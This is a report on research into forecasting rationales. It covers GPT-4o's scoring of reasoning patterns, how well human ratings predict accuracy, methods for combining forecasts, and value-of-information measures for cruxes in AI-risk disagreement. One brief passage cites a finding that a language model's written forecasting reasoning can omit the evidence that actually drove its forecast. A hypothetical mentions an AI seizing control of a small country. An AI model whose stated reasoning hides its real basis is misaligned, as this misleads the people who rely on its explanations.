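Small changes to the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o's scores. About 90% of them stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the order of the patterns. But only 60% stayed the same when they asked about one pattern at a time, in a sample of 500 rationales. Forecaster Error, a mistake in turning the rationale into a number, was one of the patterns that changed most. When asked about this pattern alone, GPT-4o found clear evidence of it in 473 of the 500 rationales. When it scored all sixty patterns together, it found any evidence of it in fewer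 than 1% of the full set.

GPT-4o therefore seems to need the other patterns for contrast. Its scores can still be useful for comparing rationales that have gone through the same process, but a score of 2 for an error is weak evidence that the rationale contains it. Karvetski and colleagues also didn't compare the scores with those of trained human coders. What GPT-4o labels as Confirmation Bias is correlated with worse accuracy, but a psychologist might not give the same rationales that label.

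### What do human readers reward?

Schwartz and colleagues had already found that tips forecasters rated highly were hardly any more likely than other tips to improve their readers' forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues tested whether ratings of the same kind, from the fourth year of ACE, predicted the accuracy of the rationale's author.

The raters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 using the project's training checklist, which included comparison classes, other perspectives and rare but important events. The researchers kept 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. These averaged 133 words, more than twice the average in the main sample. The researchers fitted the EQM model on the first three years and tested it on the fourth.

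For single forecasts, the average rating correlated with accuracy at only .07, and the EQM score at .23. For forecasters, the correlations were .40 and .50. The gap between these two might be due to chance (p = .097), because only 141 people had at least ten rated rationales. Lowering the minimum to five increased the sample to 242 people, and the gap became statistically significant (.36 against .48).

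The raters strongly preferred long rationales. Their ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count, which had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast (−.03). They also gave high ratings to rationales with many verifiable facts (r = .64). Forecasts whose rationales had more facts did tend to be more accurate, but the raters gave facts too much weight. Extreme Confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast after controlling for the other patterns, but it had almost no effect on ratings.

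The raters generally rewarded patterns that went with accuracy and penalised those that went with inaccuracy. Their mistake was mostly in how much weight they gave each one. Schwartz and colleagues found that raters also favoured tips about business deals and material goods, although these were no more helpful than others. News articles were typical of highly rated tips, while words such as "no" and "unlikely" were typical of tips that improved people's forecasts.

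Individual raters often disagreed. Pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales had an average correlation of .33 and an average kappa of .24. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, raters agreed 69% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, but that is an easier task than judging overall quality.

This disagreement can't fully explain why the ratings predicted accuracy so badly. Each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and averaging removes much of the disagreement. If two raters correlate at .33, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) gives the reliability of an average of 11 ratings as:

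(11 × .33) / (1 + 10 × .33) ≈ .84

A second group of 11 similar raters would give average ratings that correlated with the first group's at about .84. The average ratings were therefore fairly consistent, but they mostly reflected something other than accuracy.

The preference for length probably did less harm when the researchers averaged ratings for each forecaster. In the main ACE sample, people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate (r = .24), although a longer rationale did not indicate that a particular forecast was good.

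### Was the comparison fair?

GPT-4o had at least one clear advantage over the ACE raters because it had access to the forecaster's probability. Without the probability, the raters couldn't judge whether the forecast matched the rationale, which was the most useful pattern in the EQM model.

A forecast's probability can help predict its accuracy even without a rationale. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 5% and is right. On average, a forecast of 10% will score 0.0025 Brier points worse than the crowd's, and a forecast of 50% about 0.20 points worse. A program could therefore predict accuracy fairly well by ignoring the text and favouring low probabilities, much like the models that may have picked out habitual "no" forecasters on Good Judgment Open. GPT-4o's instructions didn't call for this, but the probability could still have influenced the scores it gave.

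The same problem affects the comparison with the older methods, which analyse only the text. Some of the gap between .19 and .06 may come from GPT-4o seeing the probability, rather than from it understanding the reasoning better. One could check this by predicting accuracy from the probability alone and then seeing how much the EQM score adds. Karvetski and colleagues don't report this check, or a version in which GPT-4o sees only the rationale.

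GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, such as the six-party talks not resuming in 2013, because the questions closed by 2015 and the data run to October 2023. If so, the model could have given higher ratings to forecasters who turned out to be right. People make the same mistake when they judge a decision by its result, but the ACE raters couldn't, because they gave their ratings before the outcome.

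The EQM model was trained only to predict accuracy, using tens of thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. The raters had no such training, and the researchers asked them how useful a rationale was, not how accurate the forecast would be. The result is therefore good evidence that people's ordinary impressions of quality are a poor guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence about how well people could predict accuracy if they tried to, saw the forecast probability and got regular feedback.

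### A test on questions from 2025

To test whether their results held elsewhere, Karvetski and colleagues applied the model to Team Dynamics, a separate forecasting experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. The experiment had 3,143 forecasters and 24 questions, which resolved in summer 2025. The researchers kept the weights from ACE and made only small changes to five of the sixty descriptions.

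The changes were necessary because the participants forecast quantities rather than yes-or-no events. For each question, they gave three values, which they thought had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being above the true figure. The researchers scored each value separately. For the 75% value, the penalty for guessing too low is three times as large as the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount. If a forecaster's 75% value is 100 and the true figure is 120, the penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15, but if the true figure is 80, it is 0.25 × 20 = 5. The researchers then ranked everyone on each question, because a penalty in dollars can't be compared with one in percentage points.

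The participants also rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5, based on how much these helped them update their own forecasts. The researchers analysed 42,809 rationales with at least three ratings. The table compares the correlations with those from ACE:

| Questions and level | EQM score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | .23 | .07 |
| ACE, forecasters | .50 | .40 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | .16 | .19 |
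| Team Dynamics, forecasters | .46 | .33 |

This is good evidence that memory doesn't explain most of the EQM results. GPT-4o couldn't have learned the outcomes of these questions in training, yet the correlations were only slightly lower than the .19 and .51 in the main ACE test. We can't tell whether memory caused the small drop, because the questions, the forecasters and the measure of accuracy also differed.

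The new test gives less evidence about whether GPT-4o relied on the forecasts themselves, because its prompt still included them. A general distrust of high probabilities can't explain the result, since these questions had no "no" answer to favour. But GPT-4o could still have noticed an implausible figure or a suspiciously narrow range without learning much from the rationale.

It is also unclear why the human ratings did so much better on single forecasts than they had in ACE. Part of the reason may be that the raters could see the writers' forecasts, but the paper doesn't state whether they could. The instructions also differed, and asking whether a rationale would help someone update a forecast may be a better question than asking how well it follows a checklist. The raters still gave longer rationales higher ratings, and length was the strongest single correlate of their ratings (r =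 .53).

Human readers did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (.19 against .16). The researchers report the difference as highly significant (p < .001), but their standard test treats every rationale as independent, even though thousands of them shared the same 24 questions and outcomes. A different set of questions could easily reverse the order. The safest conclusion is that people and the model did about equally well on single forecasts.

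People and the model also seem to have noticed different things, because their scores correlated at only .26. The reported correlations imply that the best weighted combination of the two would correlate at about .22 with the accuracy of single forecasts. For the accuracy of forecasters, the figure is .48, hardly better than the .46 of the EQM score alone. Human readers are therefore most useful for judging a particular forecast. For judging a person from many rationales, the model's scores are better and much cheaper, although a track record is better still where one exists.

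### Does a rationale record the real reasoning?

All these studies measure what people wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge this. They used only each person's first rationale on a question, partly because later ones were often routine notes about the passage of time.

Forecasters in ACE also had little reason to explain themselves honestly. Most competed on the accuracy of their probabilities, so a misleading rationale did not lower their scores. It might even have helped them by keeping useful information from their rivals. *Tell Me Why* (2025) proposes a way to reward people for their explanations as well as their forecasts. In its mathematical model, telling the truth about both is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The model assumes idealised participants,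 and ordinary forecasters may behave differently.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that when a language model makes a forecast, its written reasoning can leave out the evidence that changed the forecast.

Forecasters may make up some rationales after choosing a number. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the rationale. It may not matter much for deciding whom to trust. If people who can give good reasons afterwards also tend to make good forecasts, their rationales are useful evidence of skill, even if those reasons had no effect on the number. The correlations with accuracy already include any such rationales.

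Whether a rationale gives the forecaster's real reasons matters much more for finding cruxes. Suppose a forecaster writes that AI progress will be slow because chips will be scarce, but their real reason is a general distrust of dramatic predictions. News of plentiful chips would barely change their forecast, and anyone who treated the chip supply as the crux would have wasted their time. A high EQM score can't rule this out, because a skilled writer can produce a coherent rationale that has little to do with their real reasons. A better check is to ask the forecaster what probability they would give if the stated reason turned out to be false.

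### Would better-looking reasoning lead to better forecasts?

The results so far are correlations. Forecasters who use past data may be more accurate because the data help them, or because they are also better informed and more careful. In the second case, teaching everyone to mention past data wouldn't make them better forecasters.

In ACE, the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course on probability, which taught them to use comparison classes, average several estimates and avoid common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who had no training. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 43 words against 29. They also scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based, after adjusting for length. The course had taught these kinds of reasoning, so the scores reflect more than how much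 effort people put into their writing.

But the trained group was no more accurate in this sample, averaging −0.12 standard deviations compared with −0.13 for the untrained group. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, and a rough calculation suggests the course could have improved accuracy by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison may also have lost some of the benefit of randomisation, because rationales were optional and the researchers could only study people who wrote them.

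Even with a larger sample, this experiment would be a limited test of the EQM model. Of the five patterns that the course clearly increased, four had no weight in the model for forecasters, and the fifth, Statistical Reasoning, had a weight of only 0.001. The course had no clear effect on the patterns with the largest weights, such as matching the forecast to the rationale or avoiding oversimplification. The results therefore don't show whether people would forecast better if they learned to do those things. The researchers suggest an experiment that would teach people specific patterns, then measure both their rationales and their accuracy.

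## Does weighting by rationale improve a combined forecast?

On geopolitical questions, rationales have improved combined forecasts mainly by helping researchers choose forecasters. When researchers scored many rationales from each forecaster and kept the forecasters with the best scores, the combined forecast improved. Scoring each forecast by its own rationale and keeping the highest-scoring forecasts helped much less, probably because taking the median already removes most of the damage from bad forecasts.

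### Weighting forecasts, dropping forecasts and choosing people

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their mean or median, which weights everyone equally. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such one-size-fits-all methods with customised ones, such as weighted averaging, which need data on forecasters' past accuracy. Where no such data exist, the weights might be based on rationales instead.

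An organiser could use the rationales to give each forecast p a weight w, so that better-argued forecasts count for more:

Combined forecast = Σ wp / Σ w

The organiser could also give the worst-argued forecasts a weight of zero. Or they could judge each forecaster on everything that person has written and keep only the forecasts from those who rank highest, including any that come with a poor rationale.

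Suppose five people forecast 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 90%, and the person who said 90% gives no reason beyond a feeling that the event is due. The table shows how different treatments change the result:

| Treatment | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all five | 32% | 20% |
| Give the 90% half weight | 25.6% | 20% |
| Drop the 90% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Drop the 15% instead | 36.25% | 22.5% |

Dropping the 90% forecast lowers the mean by 14.5 percentage points but the median by only 2.5. If the event doesn't happen, the mean's Brier score improves from 0.10 to 0.03, and the median's from 0.04 to 0.03. The mean improves more because it depends on how far the outlier is from the other forecasts, while the median depends only on how many forecasts lie on each side. If the fifth person had said 30% instead of 90%, the mean of all five would have fallen to 20%, and the median would have stayed at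 20%.

The last row of the table shows that screening doesn't help much when the badly argued forecast is an ordinary one. Dropping the 15% forecast makes the mean more sensitive to the 90% forecast. Screening can also hurt accuracy, because if the event happens, dropping the 90% forecast worsens the mean's score from 0.46 to 0.68.

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a forum post, similarly recommends excluding badly calibrated outliers and taking the geometric mean of the remaining forecasts. If the outliers can't be excluded, it recommends a method that resists them, such as the median.

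Dropping forecasts has a cost even when they are slightly worse than the rest, because different people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors correlate at ρ. The error of the mean of n forecasts then has variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is .5, going from thirty forecasts to ten raises this variance by only about 6%, so the ten that remain don't have to be much better than average to make up for it. Going from six forecasts to two raises it by about 29%. Choosing a few favourites is therefore much riskier on a small panel than in a large crowd.

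### How do rationales compare with other signals of skill?

An organiser may have information about forecasters besides their rationales. The most obvious is past accuracy, but a track record takes weeks or months to build up. Cognitive tests can also predict accuracy, though someone has to run them. The organiser can also look at how people revise their forecasts, since accurate forecasters tend to make frequent, small changes, but that doesn't work if everyone forecasts only once.

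Karvetski and colleagues compared several of these signals with their EQM scores. For each pair of consecutive ACE tournament seasons, they fitted the EQM weights on the earlier season and tested them on the later one. Forecasters needed at least five scored questions in the earlier season and five questions with a proper rationale in the later one to be included. That left 990 forecasters across three pairs of seasons.

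The table gives the average correlation with accuracy over the three pairs. For update size, a positive figure means that people who made smaller changes were more accurate.

| Signal | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| EQM score of the single forecast | .16 | – |
| Past accuracy | .13 | .70 |
| Update size | .13 | .57 |
| EQM score of the person | .11 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
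| Older text measures of the person | .08 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

For judging single forecasts, the EQM score was the strongest signal in all three pairs of seasons, but it was only slightly stronger than past accuracy. Past accuracy measures how good someone usually is, while a rationale may show that they were guessing this time. For judging forecasters, past accuracy was by far the stronger signal, and the EQM score was about as strong as update size.

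Some of the figures for forecasters may partly reflect how many questions people answered. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions that the person had answered, so unanswered questions counted as average. A forecaster who was 0.4 standard deviations better than average on half the questions got 0.2. If the same people were active year after year, some of the .70 reflects steady participation. The EQM figure has a similar problem because its model also used the number of questions each person had answered. The .51 from the main ACE test is a cleaner estimate of how much the rationales reveal about a person, because that test used only the text patterns and didn't adjust accuracy for participation.

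Past accuracy came from the previous season, while the EQM scores, update sizes and forecast counts came from the season the researchers were trying to predict. An organiser at the start of a season would have last season's accuracy scores but none of the new season's rationales.

### Does selecting by rationale make the crowd more accurate?

A signal can predict accuracy without improving a combined forecast, so Karvetski and colleagues tested whether selecting forecasts by each signal helped. They used only questions that received thirty forecasts from eligible people within two weeks of opening, and took the first thirty on each. They ranked these by one signal at a time and kept the top twenty or the top ten. They then compared the Brier scores of the mean and median of the kept forecasts with those of the mean and median of all thirty.

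The median generally did better than the mean before any selection. Several selection rules significantly improved the mean, but fewer improved the median, as one would expect from the five-forecast example.

The clearest gains came from ranking forecasters, either by past accuracy or by the average quality of their rationales. Ranking them by the older text measures also helped in several comparisons. Ranking individual forecasts by their own rationales helped little, especially with the median, even though a forecast's EQM score was the best predictor of its accuracy.

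One reason for this is that EQM scores are much more useful for identifying very weak forecasts than for ranking the rest. Keeping the top ten of thirty mostly means choosing among decent forecasts, and taking the median had already limited the harm from the worst ones. GPT-4o, which had access to the probabilities, may also have marked down extreme forecasts partly for being extreme. If so, selecting forecasts by its scores would mostly have the same effect as taking the median.

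The researchers repeated the test with a minimum of ten questions instead of five, and again with no minimum. Ranking people remained more useful than ranking forecasts. Selecting by the single-forecast EQM score produced a significant improvement only under some combinations of question minimum, cut-off and averaging method.

The useful version therefore needs several rationales from each person. A forecasting site with regular contributors can identify each person's usual standard of reasoning, whereas a newspaper with single comments from thirty strangers can only remove the obvious guesses. Five rationales each may be enough, because the correlations for forecasters rose substantially when the researchers required at least five and only a little more when they required ten. Part of the first rise came from no longer having to fill in missing data for people who had barely taken part,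 so five is only a rough guide.

The test also gave rationales a slight advantage they wouldn't have in practice. The researchers scored people on their rationales from the whole season, including ones written after the forecasts in question. This didn't reveal any outcomes, but an organiser ranking people in the first month would have less text to work with.

### When in a question's life does the text help?

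A model can also learn from the text itself how to combine the forecasts. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, did this with 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open, which had 96,664 forecasts with rationales. The task was to answer each question "yes" or "no" on every day it was open, and they measured the percentage of days with the right answer.

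They compared a neural network with two simple rules, a majority vote and a weighted vote that adds up the probabilities for each side. If three people give "yes" probabilities of 99%, 45% and 45%, the majority vote is "no", but the weighted vote is "yes" because the probabilities add up to 1.89 for "yes" and 1.11 for "no". The weighted vote thus gives the same answer as checking whether the mean probability of "yes" is above 50%.

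The network processed the forecasts one at a time, either alone or with the text of the question and the rationales. Its input did not identify the forecasters. In the main comparison, both the network and the simple rules used each person's latest forecast from the previous ten days. Over the full time a question was open, the weighted vote was right on 78.0% of days, the network with only the probabilities on 78.8%, and the network with the question and rationales on 81.3%.

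The results changed a great deal over a question's life:

| Method | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 72.0% | 72.2% | 78.5% | 88.2% |
| Network, probabilities only | 77.3% | 78.0% | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| Network, with rationales | 77.9% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 86.2% |
| Network, with rationales and question | 78.7% | 79.8% | 81.6% | 84.7% |

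Kotamraju and Blanco conclude that rationales are useful until the last quarter, when the simple vote does better. The full network's results fit that pattern, but their table suggests that most of its early advantage came from a better way of combining the numbers. In the first quarter, the full network beat the weighted vote by 6.7 percentage points, and a network with no text beat it by 5.3.

The rationales alone added about one point or less in each of the first two quarters, 1.2 in the third and 5.1 in the last. Only the last gain was statistically significant. So the text was still informative late on, but by then the network was so much worse than a simple vote that the text couldn't close the gap. The network had no information about how long a question had been open, and near the end the crowd has usually seen enough news to get the answer right.

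Nobody knows in advance when a question's last quarter will begin, because many questions close as soon as the event happens. This makes it hard to use the text early and switch to a plain vote in the last quarter. For example, one question asked whether Italy would have a new prime minister before 1 September 2021. It opened on 28 January and closed on 13 February, so its last quarter started in the second week of February, more than six months before the deadline.

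The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty, counting as hardest those that the simple votes had most often got wrong. On the hardest quarter, the full network was right on 64.4% of days and the weighted vote on 29.3%. On the other three quarters, the weighted vote was better by 5 to 9 points. Any method that makes different mistakes from the simple votes would look good on the hardest questions, and even a coin flip would be right half the time. The comparison doesn't help anyone decide when to trust the network, since no one can tell which questions are hard until they close.

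These results also measure less than a Brier score does, because they count only whether the combined forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Moving a forecast from 49% to 51% can turn a wrong answer into a right one, while moving it from 55% to 95% changes nothing. The test set had only 88 questions, and the significance tests treated each day of a question as a separate observation, although the outcome is the same for all of them. The small differences between versions of the network could easily change with another set of questions.

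Kotamraju and Blanco analysed 400 rationales by hand to find out what unreliable ones look like. Half were by forecasters who had been right and half by forecasters who had been wrong, and all came from days on which the model got the question wrong.

| Feature of the rationale | Wrong forecasts | Right forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 words and punctuation marks | 78% | 65% |
| No logical argument | 62.5% | 47.5% |
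| Refers to earlier forecasts | 31.5% | 16% |
| Poor grammar or spelling, or not in English | 24.5% | 14.5% |
| Generic argument | 16% | 14.5% |

The differences mostly go in the expected direction, but they would make a crude filter. Removing every forecast whose rationale lacks a logical argument would leave 105 right forecasts and 75 wrong ones, raising the share of right forecasts from 50% to 58%. It would also discard 220 of the 400 forecasts, including almost half of the right ones.

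### Does it help to count people's reasons?

The most direct way to weight by rationale is to give more weight to people who offer more reasons. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, tried this on a different kind of question: whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the study. The data came from repliCATS, a project on the reliability of research. At a two-day workshop in 2019, 25 participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, assessed 25 findings whose replication results already existed.

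Each participant first gave a probability and their reasons in private. They then saw the others' answers, discussed them as a group and gave a final probability. Afterwards, analysts used a detailed manual to identify the distinct reasons in each participant's comments. One weighting scheme gave more weight to participants who gave more reasons on a finding. Another also gave more weight to those who used a wider variety of reasons across findings.

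Participants who gave more distinct reasons had better Brier scores on average. But when Hanea and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining the forecasts, both sets of reason weights did badly on the Brier score relative to the other methods and were mediocre on the other measures. The simple mean and the median also ranked low. The differences were small, with average Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15 for the 15 methods they also compared on other data, and they caution against reading much into the exact order. The study therefore doesn't support weighting by number of reasons over taking a simple average.

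One possible explanation is that the records were incomplete. The participants talked face to face, and Hanea and colleagues doubt that they always typed their reasons into the platform. Someone who made a good point aloud but didn't type it would have received no credit for it.

A more basic weakness of counting reasons is that a person can have many reasons for a mistaken view. Suppose the forecaster who said 90% in the earlier example lists six reasons and each of the other four lists two. Weighting the forecasts in proportion to the number of reasons raises the combined forecast from 32% to 49%. The earlier studies of geopolitical forecasts suggest that this is a danger, since adding reasons on one side was a weaker sign of accuracy than considering both sides.

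The best overall method in the study used no rationales. It took the simple mean and moved it further from 50%, on the theory that averaging makes a crowd's forecast too cautious. With the researchers' setting for the repliCATS data, a mean of 60% becomes about 77%, and a mean of 32% becomes about 9%. They chose this setting to suit data with known outcomes, so part of the method's success may come from that choice. The method also works only if the mean is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of the questions in their datasets.

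The width of participants' uncertainty ranges looked more useful than their reasons. Participants had also given a lower and an upper bound for each probability, and four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used the width of that range. This evidence is weak too, but two more numbers are easier to collect than an essay that has to be coded by hand. *Mathematically Aggregating Expert Judgments* (2025), a free software package, includes the study's methods, so others can test them on larger datasets.

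The median ranked low even though it did better than the mean in the ACE test. Hanea and colleagues suggest that discussion may explain the difference. Someone who still disagrees with the group after hearing its arguments may have a good reason, and the median ignores how strongly they disagree. When people forecast alone, an outlier is more likely to be a careless guess or a misread question. An organiser could use rationales to tell these cases apart, but counting the reasons in them is a poor way to do it.

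### Are rationale weights worth the trouble?

The case for weighting forecasts by rationale is strongest when forecasters have no track record. A new forecasting site has no past scores, and if its questions take years to close, it won't have any for a long time. But it has rationales from the first day, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* found that even a person's first rationale gave some evidence of their skill.

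The weights for each reasoning pattern have to come from resolved forecasts. Those forecasts can be other people's, since the ACE weights also worked in the 2025 Team Dynamics study. An organiser could therefore rank a new group of forecasters before any of their questions close.

This hasn't been properly tested yet, though. The main aggregation analysis included only forecasters with at least five scored questions from the previous season, so it left out the newcomers for whom rationales would be most useful. The check with no minimum included them but filled in missing information with average values. The 2025 study tested whether EQM scores predict accuracy, which is easier than improving a crowd's forecast.

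Rationales seem unlikely to add much where track records exist. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in ACE, gave its best forecasters more weight while still using the wider crowd. Later accuracy correlated at .70 with past accuracy and at .55 with the EQM score. These two predictors overlap because people who reason well also tend to have good records. If they correlated with each other at .5, for illustration, the best combination of them would correlate with later accuracy at about .74, a small improvement on .70. If they correlated at about .79, the EQM score would add nothing.

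When track records aren't available, the plain median is still a strong alternative to weighting by rationale. It is easy to compute, doesn't require written rationales, and gives forecasters no reason to pad them in the hope of a larger weight. It also includes people who don't explain themselves, and a scheme that ignores them will leave out some good forecasters.

Most organisers could sensibly start with the median, use rationales to choose among regular contributors until track records exist, and then give more weight to people with good records. A very low score on a single rationale is a better reason to read it than to delete the forecast. If the person who said 90% wrote only that the event feels due, the organiser loses little by leaving that forecast out, but if they linked to an announcement from that morning, the other four may not have seen the news.

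## How is the value of a crux measured?

Researchers look for cruxes to explain why forecasters disagree, which combining their forecasts doesn't do. People can easily think of hundreds of candidate cruxes, so researchers also need a way to tell which ones matter.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two measures of a crux's value. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the larger question from the answer to the crux. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's views on the larger question. The measures come from a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The project's larger question, called the ultimate question, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a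 collapse lasting at least a million years.

### Four probabilities

Call the ultimate question U and the crux C. Both measures need four probabilities from each person:

- P(U), the chance they now give to U
- P(C), the chance they give to C
- P(U given C), the chance they would give to U if C happened
- P(U given not C), the chance they would give to U if C didn't happen

The last two are conditional forecasts. One rule connects all four:

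P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U given not C)

A person's forecast today is the average of the two forecasts they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Any three of the four numbers therefore determine the fourth. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the first three and calculated P(U given not C).

The rule also means that nobody can expect to become more worried on average without contradicting themselves. A skeptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to a future in which they put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People break the rule by accident. Someone might say that P(U) is 1%, P(C) is 20% and P(U given C) is 10%, but then the case where C happens contributes 2% on its own, twice the stated P(U). Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts (2%) because they were logically inconsistent.

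### Value of information

VOI is the amount by which a person expects the answer to C to reduce their uncertainty about U. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is the average surprise a person expects when they learn the outcome. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), measured in bits, so an outcome with a 50% chance carries 1 bit and one with a 25% chance carries 2. For a yes-or-no question with a forecast of p, the entropy is:

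H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

A forecast of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible. A forecast of 25% has 0.81 bits, and a forecast of 1% has only 0.08, because someone at 1% is already nearly sure. VOI is the entropy now minus the expected entropy after C resolves:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U given not C))]

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, one for a participant concerned about AI risk and one for a skeptic. The entropies below follow from their probabilities.

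| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U given C) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U given not C) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.811 bits | 0.0808 bits |
| Entropy if C happens | 0.335 bits | 0.2126 bits |
| Entropy if C doesn't happen | 0.878 bits | 0.0384 bits |
| Expected entropy | 0.769 bits | 0.0733 bits |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.0075 bits |
| Percent of maximum | 5% | 9% |

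For the concerned participant, C is good news, perhaps a breakthrough in AI safety. The expected entropy is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or about 0.769 bits, which is 0.042 less than their current 0.811 bits.

The last row compares this value with that of the best possible crux, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. That crux would remove all 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so this one is worth about 5% as much. Rosenberg and colleagues call this figure the percent of maximum.

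If C happens, the skeptic becomes less sure that there will be no catastrophe, and their entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 0.21. The crux is still informative on average, because in the more likely case that C doesn't happen, their entropy falls by half. VOI can never be negative, even though one answer may leave a person more uncertain.

A crux worth 5% as much as an oracle's answer is good by current standards. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked superforecasters to assess popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and the best question averaged 0.28% of the value of an oracle's answer.

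### Does the definition match FRI's?

The appendix to Rosenberg and colleagues' report defines VOI differently, as an expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far a new forecast q has moved from an old forecast p:

KL = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the concerned participant's case, the KL divergence is 0.178 bits if C happens and 0.008 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives 0.042 bits again. Dai and colleagues note that the two definitions always agree, and use this to estimate VOI from prediction-market prices. The KL version also makes it easy to see how much each outcome contributes to the value. Here, about 85% comes from the case where C happens.

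FRI's published VOI figures use base-10 logarithms, so multiplying them by 3.32 converts them to bits. The percent of maximum is the same in either unit.

VOI is also the improvement a person expects in their log score on U from learning the answer to C. Using the expected improvement in Brier score instead puts the concerned participant's crux at 4.7% of the maximum, close to the figure above, but lowers the skeptic's from 9% to 1.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. That is reasonable for catastrophes, where doubling a small risk is important, but the skeptic's crux scores higher than the concerned participant's only because of this choice of scale.

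### Why likelihood ratios are not enough

A more familiar measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely C is if U is true than if U is false. Multiplying the odds of U by this ratio gives the new odds once C has happened. A high ratio identifies events that would greatly change someone's mind, but it does not measure how likely those events are.

Suppose the skeptic at 1% would jump to 50% if an AI system seized control of a small country, but gives this a chance of one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 99, compared with about 3.5 for the skeptic's crux in the table. Yet the VOI of the takeover is about 0.0002 bits, or 0.3% of the maximum, compared with 9% for the crux in the table. This is because the skeptic is almost certain to learn only that no such takeover has happened, which they already expected.

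Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags if they would raise the forecast and green flags if they would lower it. A list of red flags helps people decide in advance how to react to one. But a researcher who can investigate only a few questions will usually learn more from those with a high VOI.

### Two sources of a gap

VOI concerns one person. With two people, it also matters why their forecasts differ. Suppose Ana puts U at 21% and Ben puts it at 3.9%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

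| Source of the gap | Person | P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether C will happen | Ana | 50% | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| | Ben | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% |
| What C would imply | Ana | 30% | 56% | 6% | 21% |
| | Ben | 30% | 6% | 3% | 3.9% |

In the top half, Ana and Ben agree about what C would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. Once C resolves, the gap between their forecasts closes, because they will both be at 40% or both at 2%.

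In the bottom half, they agree that C has a 30% chance, but Ana thinks it would be alarming and Ben doesn't. If C doesn't happen, the gap shrinks from 17.1 percentage points to 3. If it does happen, the gap grows to 50 points. The average of these, weighted by 70% and 30%, is 17.1 points, the same as the starting gap.

A crux can narrow the expected gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. By the rule that connects the four probabilities, each person's forecast stays the same on average after they learn the answer. So if both use the same P(C), the average gap can't shrink, and it grows if one of the answers would reverse which of them is more worried.

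### Value of discrimination

VOD puts a number on this. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between two people by adding what each would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast, if the other is right. For forecasts of a and b, this comes to:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log₂(a/(1 − a)) − log₂(b/(1 − b))]

This is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement after C resolves:

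VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + (1 − P(C)) × D if not C]

A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, meaning the two people should disagree less once it resolves, and divergent if its VOD is negative, meaning they should disagree more. The maximum VOD equals their current disagreement, because resolving a crux can at most remove all of it.

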